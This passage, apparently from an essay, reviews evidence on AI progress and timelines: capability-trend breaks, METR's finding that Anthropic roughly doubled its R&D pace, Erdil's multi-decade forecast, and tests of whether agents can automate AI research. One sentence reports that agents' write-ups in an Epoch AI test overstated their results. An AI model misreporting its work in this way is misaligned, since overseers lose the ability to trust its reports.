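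Seventeen points are too few to pin down the size or date of a break. When Epoch AI repeatedly resampled the data, 90% of the estimates fell between 1.3 and 3.1 times for the speed-up, and between March 2023 and August 2024 for the date. The data were about 5.7 times as likely under the two lines as under a single line, so someone who had started with a 20% probability of a break should have raised it to 59%.

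Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks* doesn't compare the two lines with a smooth curve, though it acknowledges that real accelerations may be more continuous. The difference matters for forecasts because progress continues at the new rate after a single break, but keeps getting faster on an accelerating curve.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted eight kinds of curve to four measures of AI ability and tested each curve on later data. Progress had clearly sped up on three of the measures. The best fit for those three used separate lines for reasoning models and other models, with a jump between the lines and progress two to three times as fast for reasoning models. Several accelerating curves fit nearly as well, so the growth rate remains uncertain.

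The fourth measure, WeirdML, showed no acceleration. It gives models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. The three measures that sped up mostly cover programming and mathematics, where computers can check the answers and companies can use those checks to train models by reinforcement learning, so the speed-up may not extend to other work. But WeirdML had only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so the test could easily have missed a change.

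The cause of the 2024 break is also unclear. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, measures their time horizons. *METR Time Horizons* reports that these doubled about every three and a half months among models released in 2025, compared with every seven months in the original trend. *I'm confused by the change in the METR trend* points out that the faster trend began in about February or March 2024, before OpenAI released its first reasoning model that September. Several non-reasoning models are also on the faster trend.

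*General capability and capabilities generally have no good y* objects that the statistical model determines the size of each step on the index, as with IQ points. People also design benchmarks in response to what current models can do. The break could therefore be an artefact affecting both the index and METR's measure, in which case the two don't confirm each other.

Even if a break in the trend is real, nobody can use it to estimate when AGI will arrive without first choosing a score that represents AGI. Starting from a score of 174, reaching 200 would take 1.7 years at the faster rate and 3.1 years at the slower one. Reaching 300 would take eight years at the faster rate and fifteen at the slower one.

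### What METR found at Anthropic

Between August and October 2026, METR staff examined Anthropic's internal data and interviewed its researchers. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), most of the team judged that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Epoch AI had already found that progress was unusually fast for most of that earlier period.

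The public part of the evidence is Anthropic's own version of the capabilities index. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the main figures:

| Estimate | Speed relative to the earlier period |
| --- | --- |
| Main analysis of Anthropic's index | 1.9 times |
| 95% interval for that analysis | 1.5 to 2.8 times |
| Range across other ways of doing the analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
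| Including models from all developers | 1.4 times |
| Overall judgement, with values that would not surprise METR | About 2 times (1.3 to 3) |

The 95% interval covers only errors in the models' scores. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, notes that most of the alternative analyses fitted the data about equally well, and that Anthropic's relatively slow progress before late 2025 could make the later speed-up look larger than it was. From the public models alone, one could even argue that there was a single jump, with no lasting change in speed. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thinks the unreleased models rule this out.

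METR attributed perhaps 80% of the current acceleration to AI helping with research, and it ruled out faster growth in training computation as the cause. Readers can't check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers go faster.

A public record of AI progress can lag behind what companies know. In a public report in August 2026, Anthropic said that AI had not yet doubled the speed of its research. According to Brinsa, in the private version Anthropic gave a central estimate just below a twofold speedup and said the true figure might be higher. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already passed the company's early warning threshold.

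Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, estimated how much AI must be speeding up individual researchers. Better models come from more computing power and better algorithms. If only the algorithms sped up, they must have improved two to three times as fast. Finding better algorithms takes researchers' work and computing power for experiments. If these matter equally, the researchers must be working at the square of that rate, or four to nine times as fast. Ideas also get harder to find, so she settled on about ten times (Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*). In informal polls, Anthropic's staff estimated about twelve times, though METR treated those answers as very loose evidence.

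Cotra adds that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year. The extrapolation relies on about one year of data from one company. It is no better supported than the 2018 essay's inference from two quiet years, and it could be just as wrong in the opposite direction.

Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. Anthropic's benchmarks are increasingly saturated, meaning that the best models already score close to the maximum. The next apparent slowdown could therefore mean only that the tests have become too easy.

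### Erdil's case for decades

In April 2025, Ege Erdil, who helped devise the time-based rule, made one of the most careful arguments for long timelines in *The case for multi-decade AI timelines* (Erdil, 2025). He gave a median of about 20 years until AI can do all work that people can do remotely, and a 30% chance that this happens within ten.

Erdil thinks people who expect AGI soon extrapolate a vague sense of how impressive AI is. He prefers to extrapolate revenue, because it reflects what AI is worth to the people who pay for it. He estimated that remote workers worldwide earn about $20 trillion a year, and that the chip maker NVIDIA's revenue would reach that level in seven or eight years if it grew at a constant percentage rate.

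He expects growth to slow, as it did for internet companies. Their combined revenue doubled every year in the 1990s but at most twice more, after inflation, in the following 25 years. His preferred forecast assumes that NVIDIA's growth rate falls by about 30% each time its revenue doubles. NVIDIA was earning about $160 billion a year in early 2025, so it needed seven more doublings. If the first takes a year, the total depends heavily on the slowdown:

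| Fall in the growth rate with each doubling | Years to $20 trillion |
| --- | --- |
| None | 7 |
| 10% | 10 |
| 20% | 15 |
| 30% | 26 |
| 50% (the same number of dollars added each year) | 127 |

Erdil writes that any slowdown would lead to a timeline of several decades, so the exact 30% figure isn't essential. By this calculation, though, a 10% fall gives only ten years, and reaching his median of 20 years requires a fall of about 25%.

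Revenue growth at the leading AI companies has since increased. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, calculates that their combined revenue grew by a factor of 3.2 in 2024 and 4.7 in 2025, and at an annualized factor of 8 in early 2026. OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic tenfold, so part of the speedup came from Anthropic's rising share of the total. Combined growth could slow again if Anthropic can't keep up that pace as a larger company.

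Erdil's second argument is that he expects AI to need at least as much computing power as the brains of the workers it replaces. At the end of 2024, all of NVIDIA's data-centre chips together could perform about 4 × 10²¹ operations a second, compared with roughly 10²⁵ for all human brains. New AI computing capacity has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Bogaart and colleagues. If the total grows at that rate, it will match all human brains in about 2033, well before Erdil's median. But much of the growth has come from higher spending, so Erdil may still be right that it will slow.

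METR's finding is the most direct challenge to Erdil's view. He did not expect algorithms to improve much faster until AI had automated much of the economy, because researchers would run short of real-world data and of computing power for experiments. If AI has already doubled the pace at Anthropic, that expectation was wrong. He could reply that the shortages may come later, and that a doubling is still far below the tenfold acceleration in many short timelines, which he gave only about a 10% chance of happening in the next decade.

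### Fast progress, slow effects

Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan accept that AI is improving quickly and will transform society, but they expect the transformation to take a long time. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), they argue that its pace will depend more on how fast people and organisations change than on what AI can do. They take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research, but they don't assume that this will lead to superintelligence.

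Kapoor and Narayanan set out an earlier version in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They used "normal" to mean comparable to electricity or the internet, both of which transformed society.

This is a strong argument against expecting AGI to remake the economy soon after it arrives, but a much weaker one about when it will arrive, because adoption can be slow while abilities improve quickly. The same limit applies to Hanson's evidence on displaced jobs.

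They do see a growing gap between AI's ability on tasks with checkable answers and its ability on open-ended ones. If AGI requires both, its arrival date could depend on progress on open-ended tasks, however fast AI improves at mathematics and programming.

### Research that AI can't yet do alone

Epoch AI tested whether AI agents could invent a new training method (Owen and Bye, 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*). The agents had to match the gain from a recently published technique they had never seen, in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. Despite thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, the best attempt, by GPT-5.6 Sol, achieved 15% of that gain, and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. The agents' write-ups also overstated their results.

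This is good evidence about those two models, but a single test with one target can't show a rate of progress. Such scores can also go out of date quickly. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that in six months of 2026, the best models went from struggling with the strategy game Slay the Spire to winning over 90% of runs at its basic difficulty.

Inventing training methods is also like the areas that sped up in that a computer can measure whether a new method works. Companies could therefore train models on this task as they did on mathematics, though each attempt requires an expensive experiment. A convincing sign of a shift would be a model that matches most of the gain from several methods that people published after its training ended.

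The result is compatible with METR's conclusion, reported in Bot Mutiny, that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without people. One Anthropic researcher said that people used to skip experiments that took a day or two to set up, but now tried far more ideas. AI can greatly speed up research this way while people still choose the ideas.

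Open-ended research is harder to judge. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents two questions that human researchers had already worked on but not yet published. The agents did all the engineering, but those researchers rejected both results. Two failures are a very short record, since agents that succeeded half the time would still fail twice in a row one time in four. In a broader test, Epoch AI gave six models eleven tasks from its own work, including drafting short research articles, and concluded that the models couldn't yet automate that work.

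There is less reason to expect reinforcement learning, the cause of the recent speed-up, to help with research judgement. Experts need time to decide whether a question was worth asking or whether an experiment answered it, and they often disagree. This makes it hard to collect the millions of reliable judgements that reinforcement learning would need. The obstacle would have been overcome if, across dozens of questions, reviewers accepted AI projects as often as human ones without knowing who had done the work.

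Learning on the job is another weak point. A new employee usually improves a lot in the first few months, but Wiblin notes that AI models soon level off. He saw little progress on this in 2025. One year is too short to extrapolate from, and the field has no agreed measure of this kind of learning. Researchers could test for it by giving a model the same job for six months and comparing its work in the first and last weeks.

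### More code, few more releases

The economists Demirer, Musolff and Yang found in 2026 that AI had raised programmers' coding activity by up to 180%, but software releases by only 30%. Downloads did not rise to match. A sceptic could take this as evidence that AI's apparent progress produces little of value.

Another explanation may be that AI speeds up only part of the work. Suppose that writing code takes 36% of the work in a release, and that AI makes this part 2.8 times as fast and changes nothing else. Releases would then be 1/(0.64 + 0.36/2.8), or about 1.3, times as frequent. Even if writing code took no time at all, they would be only about 1.6 times as frequent, because testing, reviewing and deciding what to build would still take as long as before.

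The gap between coding activity and software releases may show which tasks AI had not yet sped up, and it can close quickly if AI learns to do those tasks too. Some of them, such as testing, have results that can be checked. Others depend on what customers want, and better AI can't create more hours for people to use software. To show a shift, releases would have to rise nearly as fast as coding activity, and people would have to use the new software.

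The evidence on whether AI tools speed up programmers has already changed once. In the first half of 2025, a METR experiment with 16 experienced developers found that AI tools made them 19% slower. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) described newer data suggesting that the latest models were speeding developers up.
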